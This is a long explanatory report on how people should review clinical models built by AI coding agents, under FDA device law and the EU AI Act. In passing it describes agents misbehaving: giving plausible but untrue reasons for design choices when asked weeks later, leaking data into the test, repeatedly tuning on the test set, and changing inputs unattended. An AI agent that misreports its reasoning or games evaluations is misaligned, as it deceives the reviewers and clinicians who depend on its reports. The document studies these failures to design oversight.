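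A colleague could test a review by planting ten known errors in a copy of the project, such as a late laboratory value or a reversed inequality, and counting how many the reviewer finds. No study seems to have tested whether this makes reviewers more careful, but it would measure detection, which can't be judged from a reviewer's comments alone. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects.

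One such exercise gives only a rough estimate of how well an individual reviewer finds errors. A reviewer who finds seven of ten planted faults could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so a hospital would have to combine results from several projects. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones, and someone must make sure that the altered copy is never put into use.

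Finally, objecting should take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction required extra work. If approving takes one click but objecting requires a written explanation, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve. A form could ask for the same short explanation either way, along with the line of code or the patient records the reviewer looked at.

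### The objection that sign-off only moves the blame

In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do the oversight expected of them. In his view, the policies then do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt and letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the people who were supposed to catch the errors.

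A clinician might approve a plain-language description of a clinical model's setup without seeing the agent's code. If that code wrongly excludes some patients, the model could later miss disease in that group. The clinician's signature would not have made the model safer, but the hospital could use it to blame the clinician, who couldn't have judged the code.

One reply is that Green's evidence mostly concerns officials who use an algorithm's advice to decide individual cases. People who review a model during development have more time and can change the model itself. The head-injury team found leaked scan results and a weak hospital campus, and corrected both problems. Such review can therefore work, but this was an expert team reviewing a system it had built, and nobody knows what it missed.

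*The End of Code Review* (June 2026) starts from the same human weaknesses but argues that agents should take over code inspection, with several independent agents having to agree before a change is accepted. It concedes that a model may overlook the kinds of faults it tends to produce, and the best AI reviewers in CR-Bench-v2 found only about a third of known defects. Replacing the human reviewer would also leave open who is responsible for the result.

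Bodkin and colleagues accept much of the criticism and write that approval without comprehension is meaningless. They propose making approval depend on proof that the reviewer understands the work. Green would go further and require an institution, before relying on an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works.

I think Green's objection holds against any approval that covers more than the signer can check, including a clinician's approval of code. It is much weaker against a developer who has read the filters, found most of the deliberately planted faults in a test and can stop the final test from running. A hospital that wants to rely on human review should therefore measure how often its own reviewers find faults. If they keep missing a certain kind, the hospital has to add a software check, bring in someone with different knowledge or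 decide not to build that model, and its management is responsible for that choice.

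## What device quality rules and United States law require

A hospital can choose to test its own reviewers, but for some models the law requires people to review the design and keep records of it. In the United States, this depends mainly on whether the model is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and inspects their manufacturers, the companies or other legal persons responsible for a device's design and safety. Separate legal questions arise when a hospital builds a model only for its own patients, but the hospital can still use the same rules as a standard.

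### When a clinical model is a medical device

Software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a device. In December 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets four conditions, and the software has to meet all of them:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG.
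- It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional, or gives that person recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's final but nonbinding guidance on these conditions. The version of 29 January 2026 makes only a minor correction to the 6 January version, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

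Lawyers disagree about how much changed in January. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* describes a significant shift in the FDA's approach, including the withdrawal of an older guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, which the decision support guidance still refers to. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that many existing policies remain and that the changes are not a fundamental deregulation.

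Software that gives a single answer still fails the condition about recommendations, so it is legally a device. However, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA could change this policy.

The pneumothorax model is clearly a device because it analyses an image. It would still be a device if it gave several possible diagnoses instead of one, since the FDA also regulates software that produces a ranked list of diagnoses from an image. The melanoma model is a device for the same reason. A photograph of the skin counts as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if the photograph was taken for another reason.

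Risk scores drawn from notes are harder to classify, as the two models from the HACHI studies show. This is my reading of the guidance, and the FDA has not ruled on either model:

| Condition | Pneumothorax classifier | Head-injury score | Kidney-injury score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No analysis of images or signals | Fails | Meets it, if the only input is notes | Meets it, if the only input is notes |
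| Medical information | Fails | Probably meets it | Probably meets it |
| Recommendation, not a specific diagnosis | Fails | Doubtful, since it gives one risk for an injury the child may already have | Doubtful, but the FDA may not enforce the rules |
| Independent review by the clinician | Fails if it sorts urgent cases | Probably fails, because the decision is urgent | Can meet it with good documentation |

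The two scores differ mainly in how much time the clinician has. The FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation in an urgent situation, so it regulates software that raises an alarm for sepsis or predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. An emergency doctor deciding whether to scan a child who may have a brain bleed is in a similarly urgent situation. The kidney-injury score is closer to a program that estimates complications after a lung transplant to help with planning. The FDA gives that program as an example of software for which it doesn't intend to enforce device rules.

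The condition about medical information also excludes some odd variables, because accepted sources must support the information's relevance to patient care. They support the relevance of loss of consciousness, but probably not that of a variable in the first head-injury model that recorded only whether the note mentioned a Glasgow score.

An agent can change a model's legal status by changing its inputs. The FDA treats single vital signs from separate clinical encounters as medical information, but it treats hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a pattern, and a model that uses a pattern can count as a device. In the Indiana competition entry, the agent proposed feeding ten days of raw vital signs into the discharge model. If an agent made such a change during an unattended loop, an exempt model could become a device without anyone noticing, because the log would show only a higher score.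 The specification should therefore list the permitted kinds of input.

Even a model that analyses only medical information needs documentation to stay exempt. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, which patients the data came from, and how well it performed. The output should also show when expected information is missing. In one of the FDA's examples, software uses the radiologist's written report and other records to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA regards it as a device because clinicians can't see which inputs it uses, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables drove a recommendation. A hospital that has kept good records at each review point would have most of this information.

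### Design reviews under ISO 13485

A device manufacturer must follow the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026 and gives legal force to an international standard, ISO 13485:2016. The FDA published the rule, with its replies to public comments, in *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). The regulation's design requirements apply to devices in the two higher risk classes, II and III, and to class I devices "automated with computer software", so they cover practically every clinical model that is a device.

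Development begins with a plan. Auditors trained with FDA material learn to check the plan for the stages of development, the checks appropriate to each stage, and who is responsible for them. The manufacturer then writes the design inputs, which are the requirements for use, performance and safety. For an agent-built model, the inputs would be an expanded version of the specification. The design outputs include the code, the trained model, its operating threshold and the instructions for use.

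The manufacturer has to verify that the outputs meet the inputs and validate that the device meets its users' needs in its intended use. In the earlier example, a billing code misses half of the patients with kidney injury. If the specification defines the outcome by that code, the model could pass verification with an excellent score, but it should fail validation because doctors need to know who has kidney injury. This is another meaning of "validation", and an agent's validation score doesn't establish that the device would pass either test.

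Manufacturers must also control design changes. StarFish Medical's *How ISO 13485:2016 section 7 changes impact your QMS* explains that a review of a design change must consider its effect on the product and on risk management. The FDA expects manufacturers to document changes made after they approve the initial inputs, but not to record every idea from the very early stages of design. In the Aachen prototype, all thirty runs come after that approval, so the agent's log is part of the design record, and a manufacturer should not delete it once the best version is known.

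A click on "approve" may not be enough, because where ISO 13485 requires approval of a document, the FDA takes this to mean a signature and a date, which can be electronic. Anyone whose work affects quality must be competent through education, training, skills and experience, and the manufacturer must keep records of this. A clinician who can't read code could competently approve the intended use, but I don't see how a manufacturer could justify making that person the only reviewer of the code.

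FDA inspectors, whose instructions are in *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), hold manufacturers responsible for their devices from design to monitoring after sale. The FDA's question-and-answer page *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) states that a certificate of conformity with ISO 13485 doesn't exempt anyone from inspection. If a manufacturer violates the regulation, the device is legally "adulterated", and the FDA can act against the people responsible.

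Inspectors may now also read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule exempted. Some companies objected that the exemption helped keep such reports complete and useful. The FDA replied that regulators elsewhere already see them. The same concern applies to the planted-error tests proposed earlier. A manufacturer that includes them in its internal audits may have to show an inspector that its reviewers found, for example, only seven of ten faults, so it might prefer not to run the tests. Its best protection is probably to record what it changed in response to the results.

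### Whether a reviewer must be independent

The old rule, 21 CFR 820.30(e), required every design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. The new rule does not explicitly require this, as several commenters noticed and the FDA confirmed.

Clause 7.3.5 of ISO 13485 requires design reviews to include representatives of the functions concerned with the stage being reviewed, along with other specialist personnel. The FDA says this gives manufacturers enough flexibility to balance their resources with "the important contribution of independent review". Manufacturers may choose who takes part in each review. The FDA still recommends reviews at major decision points, and small companies may adapt them to their needs.

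The new rule therefore requires less independence but still requires a mix of expertise. A clinician who wrote the request and then approved the agent's code alone would not have met the old rule. That clinician would probably not meet the new one either, because nobody from software development took part. A developer who supervised the agent and a clinician who made the request could now review the work together without an outsider. In the earlier example with 100 faults, such a pair missed far fewer than two developers did, so the mix of expertise, which the FDA kept, may be the more valuable protection.

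I would still include an independent reviewer, for the reasons given earlier. A second agent would be a poor choice because ISO 13485 refers to representatives and personnel, which I take to mean people.

### Risk management and the software life cycle

ISO 14971 is the usual standard for managing medical device risks. The FDA did not incorporate it into the new rule, so manufacturers may use another method. They must still manage risk throughout a device's life, because ISO 13485 requires it.

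ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. To estimate the likelihood, a manufacturer traces the events that lead from a fault to an injury. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients without a chest drain, the model misses 16 cases of pneumothorax. Suppose an emergency department reads unflagged images later, and the delay seriously harms one in twenty of the patients it affects:

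```
missed patients            = 16 per 1,000
seriously harmed if missed = 1/20
expected serious harm      = 16 × 1/20 = 0.8 per 1,000 patients
```

The manufacturer then decides whether this risk is acceptable and how to reduce it. A lower threshold would miss fewer patients, but the extra false alarms could delay other urgent images. The harm from those delays needs a separate estimate. The clinician has to supply the one-in-twenty figure, or a better one, because neither the code nor the test results contain it.

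The standard also ranks the remedies, with a safer design first, a protective measure in the device second, and information for users last. By this ranking, software that withholds the pneumothorax model's score when it detects a drain is better than a warning in the manual.

IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, from planning and requirements to testing, release and maintenance. It is voluntary in the United States, but the FDA recognizes it and many manufacturers follow it. The standard has three safety classes. Class A is for software that can't contribute to an unacceptable risk of harm, class B for software that could contribute to a non-serious injury, and class C for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. Manufacturers must document more design and testing for higher classes.

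A missed pneumothorax can kill, so the model would start in class C. A manufacturer may count safeguards outside the software and argue for a lower class, for example because a radiologist reads every image. But a radiologist who has seen the model's answer is not a fully separate safeguard, because wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, as the mammography experiment showed.

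IEC 62304 also requires manufacturers to track software that others wrote. If an agent adds a public library, the manufacturer must record its name and version. For classes B and C, the manufacturer must also state what the library has to do and examine its published list of known faults. The standard, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, has no specific rules for training data. A project could therefore follow it carefully and still have the leaks and mislabelled patients that LeakBench and chart review are meant to find.

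### The agent's code and the agent as a tool

An agent raises two separate questions under these rules, about the code it leaves in the device and about the agent itself.

The FDA defines a component as anything, including software, that the manufacturer intends to include in the finished device. This definition covers the code that prepares a radiograph, runs the trained model and applies the threshold, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. The manufacturer must verify that code.

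The training code, the evaluation code and the agent are usually not deployed to the clinic with the model, so a different requirement applies to them as tools. According to RAPS's *Quality Management Systems for Drugs and Devices*, ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to validate software used in the quality system, including software for design, development and testing, before its first use and after any changes. I think this covers a coding agent that writes and tests a device's software, although no regulator seems to have addressed such agents directly.

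The same program can fall into both groups. When researchers use the chest-drain detector to label training images, it is a tool. If the finished product uses it to withhold scores for patients with drains, it becomes part of the device and needs verification as device software.

Validating an agent is difficult because it can behave differently each time. Ten runs without a leak, as in the LeakBench experiment, are far too few. To show with the same confidence that an agent leaks in fewer than 1% of runs, a manufacturer would need about 370 such runs in a row. At fifteen hours per Aachen cycle, doing them one after another would take about 230 days and would test for only one kind of error.

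Checking everything the agent produces reduces the risk, but the FDA writes that manufacturers should not rely solely on inspection and testing to ensure that their processes are adequate. A manufacturer should therefore also validate the agent. It can do this for a narrow purpose, such as writing training code from an approved specification, by running the agent on short tasks with known traps. Developers still review the code for each real project. The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance, which became final in September 2025, takes a similar approach to quality-system software in general, with more testing where a failure would put patients at greater risk.

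A company that hosts an agent's language model may replace or update it, and the manufacturer would then have to judge whether its tests of the agent still apply. The manufacturer should keep the same model version where it can, save the agent's standing instructions, and repeat the tests when either changes. The hosting company is also a supplier, so ISO 13485 requires the manufacturer to evaluate it according to the risk. The FDA warns that a supplier's certificate may not be enough.

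The manufacturer can also track how often the agent's work fails review. The FDA gives the example of a moulding process with a normal rejection rate of 5%, where the manufacturer must investigate if the rate rises to 10%. If developers usually reject one in twenty of an agent's data-preparation scripts and then start rejecting one in ten, the company hosting the language model may have changed it. A fall in the rate also needs attention, because the reviewers may have become less careful.

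### The FDA's AI guidance and good machine learning practice

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software functions. I know of no final version, so manufacturers should treat its recommendations as proposals and check for a newer text before applying to the FDA. The draft describes what an application should contain, including how the manufacturer collected and labelled the data and kept test data separate, how the model performed in relevant patient groups, and what users need to know. It concerns AI inside a device, so it does not cover a coding agent that builds a model and then plays no part in its use, even if it covers the model itself.

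Good machine learning practice is a set of ten principles that the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in October 2021. An international forum of device regulators adopted its own version in January 2025. The principles are not law, unlike the EU AI Act, but several address mistakes that agents have already made. Under them, training and test data should be independent of each other, and data should represent the intended patients. Manufacturers should also use expertise from several disciplines throughout a device's life, which a clinician working alone with an agent can't easily do.

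Another principle concerns how well the human and the AI perform as a team. A pneumothorax model that scores well alone might still make radiologists less accurate if they trust it when it is wrong. Neither the agent's validation score nor its final test measures this, so the manufacturer would have to test the model with radiologists.

### What an agent may retrain under an approved plan

A manufacturer usually has to apply again before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Act has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. Under the FDA's December 2024 final guidance on such plans for AI, a plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits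 and risks.

Suppose the FDA had cleared the pneumothorax model for helping radiologists to sort images of adults. A plan for retraining might include these rules:

```
permitted change:  retrain the same network on new adult chest radiographs
                   from the same types of scanner
labels:            two radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements
test:              one run on new patients, outside the agent's environment
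accept only if:    sensitivity is at least 85%
                   specificity is at least 80%
                   partial correlation with chest drains is at most 0.10
otherwise:         keep the old version
```

The agent could carry out the retraining, since the plan fixes what may change and how the manufacturer must test it. Other changes would need more than the plan:

| Change | What the manufacturer must do |
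|---|---|
| Retrain on new images that fit the plan | Follow the plan and document the result |
| Lower the operating threshold | Assess whether a new submission is necessary, unless the plan gives a permitted range |
| Switch to a network the agent found in the literature | The same assessment, unless the plan describes the switch and its tests |
| Include children | New submission, because the intended patients have changed |
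| Rule out pneumothorax without a radiologist | New submission, because the intended use has changed |

An instruction to keep any change that raises the score would not work as a plan, because the FDA could not tell from it what would change. The Aachen loop would need much tighter limits before a manufacturer could run it under such a plan.

The plan's limit of one test is also important, because repeated testing would give inadequate models more chances to pass by luck. Suppose the test set contains 138 patients with a pneumothorax. A retrained model with a true sensitivity of 80% would have about a 6% chance of passing the 85% limit. If the agent could submit thirty such models and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 85%. The chance would be lower in practice, because all the models would be tested on the same patients, but still far too high.

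### Which requirement applies at which stage

The table assumes the model is a device. "Binding" means the requirement is part of United States law, even where the manufacturer can choose how to meet it.

| Stage | What people must check or decide | Source | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The stages of development, and who reviews each one | ISO 13485, planning | Binding |
| Specification | Intended use, performance and safety requirements, with a signed approval | ISO 13485, inputs | Binding |
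| Specification | Possible harms, and how much risk is acceptable | ISO 14971 | Voluntary method for a binding duty |
| Data | Whether patients are representative, labels are sound and test data are separate | Good machine learning practice; draft AI guidance | Not binding |
| Code | Whether the code and trained model meet the specification | ISO 13485, outputs and verification | Binding |
| Code | Software design, tests, outside libraries and known faults | IEC 62304 | Voluntary |
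| Code | Whether the agent and the evaluation code are fit for their purpose | ISO 13485, validation of quality-system software | Binding, but untested for agents |
| Finished model | Whether it meets users' needs in its intended use | ISO 13485, validation | Binding |
| Finished model | Whether a later change fits the approved plan or needs a new submission | ISO 13485, change control; section 515C | Binding |
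| All four | Whether the right functions and specialists took part in the review | ISO 13485, review | Binding |

The data stage is the only stage without its own binding rule, although faults in the data often cause an agent's most misleading scores. A manufacturer can close part of this gap by writing data checks into the design inputs, such as a requirement that no variable date from after the prediction time. Verification must then include these checks, and an inspector can ask to see the result.

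## What European Union rules require

The European Union has adopted a separate binding rule for the data stage, which United States law lacks. The rule is part of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, whose duties for medical devices do not apply yet. A clinical model in the EU has to meet the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) now, and will have to meet both laws once those duties apply.

The AI Act's best-known rule, Article 14 on human oversight, concerns people who supervise a finished system in use. When a coding agent builds the system, the articles on how the provider (roughly, the manufacturer) develops it matter more.

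### How a clinical model becomes high-risk

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it now stands. Under Article 6(1), a clinical model is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a third party to assess that device. The third party is a notified body, an organisation that national authorities have designated for such assessments.

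The MDR's definition of a device includes software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis, prediction, prognosis or treatment. It has no equivalent of the United States exemption for decision support, so the kidney-injury score would be a device in the EU even if clinicians could review the basis for every prediction. The device's risk class then depends on Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR:

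| Use of the software, and possible harm | Class | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Informs a diagnostic or treatment decision that could cause death or irreversible harm | III | Required |
| Informs a decision that could cause serious harm or an operation | IIb | Required |
| Informs other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Required |
| Neither informs such decisions nor monitors the body | I | Usually not required |

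Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, as AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* confirms, so nearly every clinical model that uses AI is high-risk under the AI Act. A manufacturer and a notified body might disagree about whether the pneumothorax model belongs in class IIb or III, but it is high-risk in either class.

In June 2025 the EU's device and AI coordination bodies published joint guidance on the two laws as a set of frequently asked questions (European Commission, *MDCG 2025-6*, 2025). According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), the guidance confirms that the AI Act leaves a device's class unchanged. It also lets manufacturers add the AI Act's controls to their existing quality system and technical documentation, as long as they fully meet both laws. Article 8(2) of the AI Act makes manufacturers responsible for complying with both, so they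 should not rely on the claim in a summary on DocMCP's *MDCG 2025-6* page that the more specific law takes precedence where the two overlap.

The AI Act covers only machine-based systems that infer outputs from inputs. It would apply if a language model answered the five head-injury questions from the notes, but not if doctors answered them on paper, even though an agent had found the questions. It is less clear whether the Act covers a program that only adds up five fixed weights. The Commission recently consulted on guidelines for classifying high-risk systems, and Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that MedTech Europe, an industry association, expects legal uncertainty for devices that combine rules with AI.

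### Which date applies to medical devices

The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because of product law. The date for medical devices is therefore 2 August 2028, although older guides, such as GMP Publishing's summary of the joint guidance, still give 2 August 2027.

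Some emergency models may have to comply earlier, because Annex III also lists systems for emergency patient triage. The agent's manual recommends the pneumothorax model for sorting urgent cases in emergency care, which might count as triage. Under the Omnibus, a system covered by both Annex III and device law follows the assessment procedure of device law. The recital that explains the two dates does not address this overlap, so a manufacturer of such a model should plan for December 2027 unless a regulator confirms the later date.

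Models already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, in which case the manufacturer must comply in full. One lawfully supplied unit is enough to exempt every unit of the same type and model. If an agent replaced the pneumothorax model's network with a different kind of network, the manufacturer would probably lose the exemption.

### The proposal to take devices out of the AI Act's main rules

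The MDR is in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's requirements apply directly alongside it. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and the product's own law is supposed to cover the rest. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) explains.

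Parliament had sought the same move in the Digital Omnibus. The final compromise of 7 May 2026 moved machinery to Section B but, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, left medical devices out. MedTech Europe (2026), which had campaigned for a single set of rules under device law, called this "not the outcome" it had sought.

The Omnibus instead gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law protects patients at least as well. It may limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. These articles include all the development duties described below but not Article 26, which covers hospitals that use a system.

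The Commission's separate proposal on device law is still before the legislature. In July, six consumer, healthcare, digital rights and standards organisations called it an unacceptable rollback in a joint letter, according to MLex's *AI medical devices shouldn't be removed from EU AI law's scope* (2026). Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both device law and the AI Act, and have the Commission write rules adapted to AI devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the member states' governments.

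The proposal would also change Rule 11. As AboutPharma describes it, software that informs or guides care in non-serious situations would fall into class I, and its manufacturer could certify it without a notified body. This software would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1), even if devices stayed in Section A. Models for serious or critical conditions would remain in the higher classes, so the change would probably not help makers of pneumothorax or melanoma models.

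### Risk management

Article 9 requires the provider to identify a system's risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. For example, the agent's manual warns against using the pneumothorax model on children, but a busy emergency department might use it on them anyway. The provider must then estimate what would happen and decide whether a warning is enough. An agent can draft a list of hazards, but a person should decide which risks are acceptable and record the reasons.

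The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The Act doesn't explain what makes a threshold probabilistic. One sensible approach is to require that the whole 95% confidence interval lie above the chosen limit. For a minimum sensitivity of 85% and 138 test patients with a pneumothorax, the calculation is:

```
required share = 0.85 + 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 138) ≈ 0.9096
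required cases = 0.9096 × 138 ≈ 125.5, so 126
```

A model that found 118 of the 138 would pass a simple 85% limit, but it would need to find 126 to pass this one. The clinician and the developer should choose between these rules and record the choice before the final test. If the agent chooses the metric during the loop, its log can serve as proof of when it did so, but somebody still has to confirm that the metric suits the intended purpose.

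### Data governance

Article 10 is the EU's binding rule for the data stage. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The article also lists subjects that the provider's data practices have to cover:

| Subject in Article 10 | What a person should decide or record after an agent's work |
|---|---|
| Design choices | Which exclusion rules the agent chose by itself, and whether they are justified |
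| Origin of the data | Why the hospital first collected the records, and who let the agent use them |
| Labelling, cleaning and enrichment | Which labels the agent made, and how many of them a clinician checked |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | Whether a billing code is good enough evidence of the disease |
| Quantity and suitability | Whether there are enough patients from each important group |
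| Possible biases | Which groups to compare, and how to correct a harmful difference |
| Gaps and shortcomings | Which patients are missing, and whether to narrow the intended purpose |

For the wrist-fracture model, a provider would have to describe how the agent labelled most of the training images and give evidence that the boxes it drew were accurate, probably by having a radiologist check a sample.

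The data must also reflect the place where staff will use the model, as far as the model's purpose requires. The current pneumothorax model was trained on American images, so a European provider would have to explain why those images suit its patients or add local images.

If staff use a model at admission, a laboratory result from after the prediction time would be a serious shortcoming in the model's data. The provider would have to deal with it under Article 10, even though the article does not mention leakage. Repeated use of the test set causes a similar problem. The Act defines validation data as data for tuning and testing data as data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market, so a test set that an agent has used for tuning no longer qualifies as testing data.

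Checking for bias may require sensitive data, such as ethnicity. The new Article 4a allows providers to use such data exceptionally, on several conditions. One condition is that no other party may access the data, and a coding agent that runs on an outside company's servers could breach it by reading them. The provider must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so someone needs to make sure the agent's logs don't keep a copy. It would be safer to run the bias check with a fixed program on the hospital's own computers and give the agent only the totals.

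### Documentation, accuracy and the quality system

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation before the model goes on the market, and Annex IV lists what it must contain. The provider has to describe how it developed the model, which outside tools and pre-trained models it used, why it made its main design choices, and what the model optimizes. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

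An agent can collect much of this automatically, but it should record its reasons for design choices before each run. If the log contains only scores, an agent that has to explain a choice weeks later may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with it. The developer can compare the recorded reasons with the code for the changes that remain in the final model.

Annex IV also requires test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Signing them is the most specific task the AI Act gives people during development. Whoever signs should at least know which version of the code produced the results, whether anyone had used the test patients' data before, and how many versions the agent tried.

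Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the instructions for use must state the model's accuracy. A person has to decide which figures describe the intended patients. For the pneumothorax model, these are the figures for images without a chest drain. The article also covers attacks through manipulated training data or pre-trained components. An agent could introduce a manipulated component by downloading a pre-trained model, so the developer should approve download sources in advance.

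Article 17 requires a quality system with written procedures for design, testing, data management and changes to the model. Device manufacturers can add these procedures to the quality system they already run under ISO 13485. The system also has to set out the responsibilities of management and staff, so the provider should name a person for each review point rather than record only that the agent checked it.

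### What Article 14 requires before the model is in use

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the hospital to take, or both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the model's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system.

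These requirements affect what the agent has to build. For example, the fracture detector maps where the fracture is, which helps a radiologist interpret the output. Adding this map to a finished model could have meant retraining it, so the clinician should include future users' needs in the specification before training starts.

Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The provider must enable users to remain aware of this tendency, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. A sentence in the manual might satisfy this wording, but the mammography experiment suggests that it would be a poor safeguard by itself.

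A provider could do more by showing the model's miss rate beside the result, or by displaying "no alert" instead of "normal". These measures also need testing with clinicians, because extra information can distract them. The Act requires the provider to assess which oversight measures the system needs and document the assessment, but it doesn't require a trial showing that automation bias has fallen.

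### Who has which duties

The provider's duties are in Article 16 and those of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, are in Article 26.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Meets the design and data requirements, runs a quality system and has the model assessed | Assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| During use | Monitors performance and corrects faults | Follows the instructions, monitors the model, reports problems and usually keeps logs for at least six months |
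| Data | Answers for the training, validation and test data | Answers for the suitability of any input data it controls |

An organisation is the provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and then supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that has a coding agent build a clinical model and then sells the model is the provider, even if none of its staff wrote any code. The agent can't be the provider because it is neither a person nor an organisation. A hospital that builds a model and puts it into service for its own patients can be both provider and deployer, although medical device law partly exempts such models.

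The joint guidance also distinguishes the deployer from the "user" in device law. In an emergency department, the hospital is the deployer and the doctor who reads the model's output is the user.

A hospital that buys a model can become its provider by changing it substantially. Under the Act, a change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Retraining by the hospital's own AI agent could easily meet this definition. The original provider must then usually supply documentation and explain known faults, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

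The coding agent's supplier also has duties. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of tools and services used in it, to give the provider the information it needs to comply. It is not entirely clear whether this covers tools used only during development, but the Act's recitals mention suppliers that help with training and testing, so a provider should seek such an agreement with the agent's supplier. The agreement could cover notice of model updates and access to old versions.

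The hospital or company is also a deployer of the coding agent. Under Article 4, it must support the AI literacy of staff who use the agent, taking account of their knowledge and experience. Since the Omnibus, it does not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### Research before a model enters service

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, but other laws, including data protection law, still apply.

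The thirty runs in Aachen therefore don't breach the AI Act, even if nobody reads the log. The articles on development are best read as conditions that the finished system must meet before a provider may supply it or put it into service, though at first they seem to contradict this conclusion. Deleting the log of a research project doesn't breach the Act either, but a company that later wants to sell the model may be unable to show how the data was chosen or whether the test limits were set before the test, and might have to repeat part of the work.

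The exemption for development does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If a hospital runs the pneumothorax model on live patients for a month and hides the results from the doctors, no patient's treatment changes, but the test could still count as real-world testing because it takes place outside a laboratory. The Omnibus lets providers test device AI under real-world conditions if they follow the Act's safeguards, and device law may add its own rules on clinical studies. A hospital should settle this with its ethics committee and regulator before it connects the model to live records.

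If the hospital starts using the model to decide who needs urgent treatment, the model is no longer solely for research, even if its manual describes it as a research artifact. That description does not settle the model's legal status.

### Whether development needs a human in the loop

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to "design and develop" high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. The clinical model has to allow human oversight in the clinic, but the article does not require anyone to watch the agent that builds it. The phrase "design and develop" gives some support to the claim that the Act requires a human in the loop of model development, but it refers to building a system that people can oversee later. A general coding agent is also not a high-risk system merely because it writes medical software, since its supplier does not intend it to diagnose or treat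 patients.

The Act explicitly requires people to approve individual results in remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. No article requires anyone to approve a training run, a code change or the choice of the winning version.

The Act does require people to take responsibility for the development. Staff need defined responsibilities, the provider has to judge the remaining risk, and the people responsible must sign the test reports. Article 15 of the MDR, which already applies, also requires a manufacturer to have a qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person must ensure that the manufacturer properly checks each device's conformity before release. Small companies may use an outside expert.

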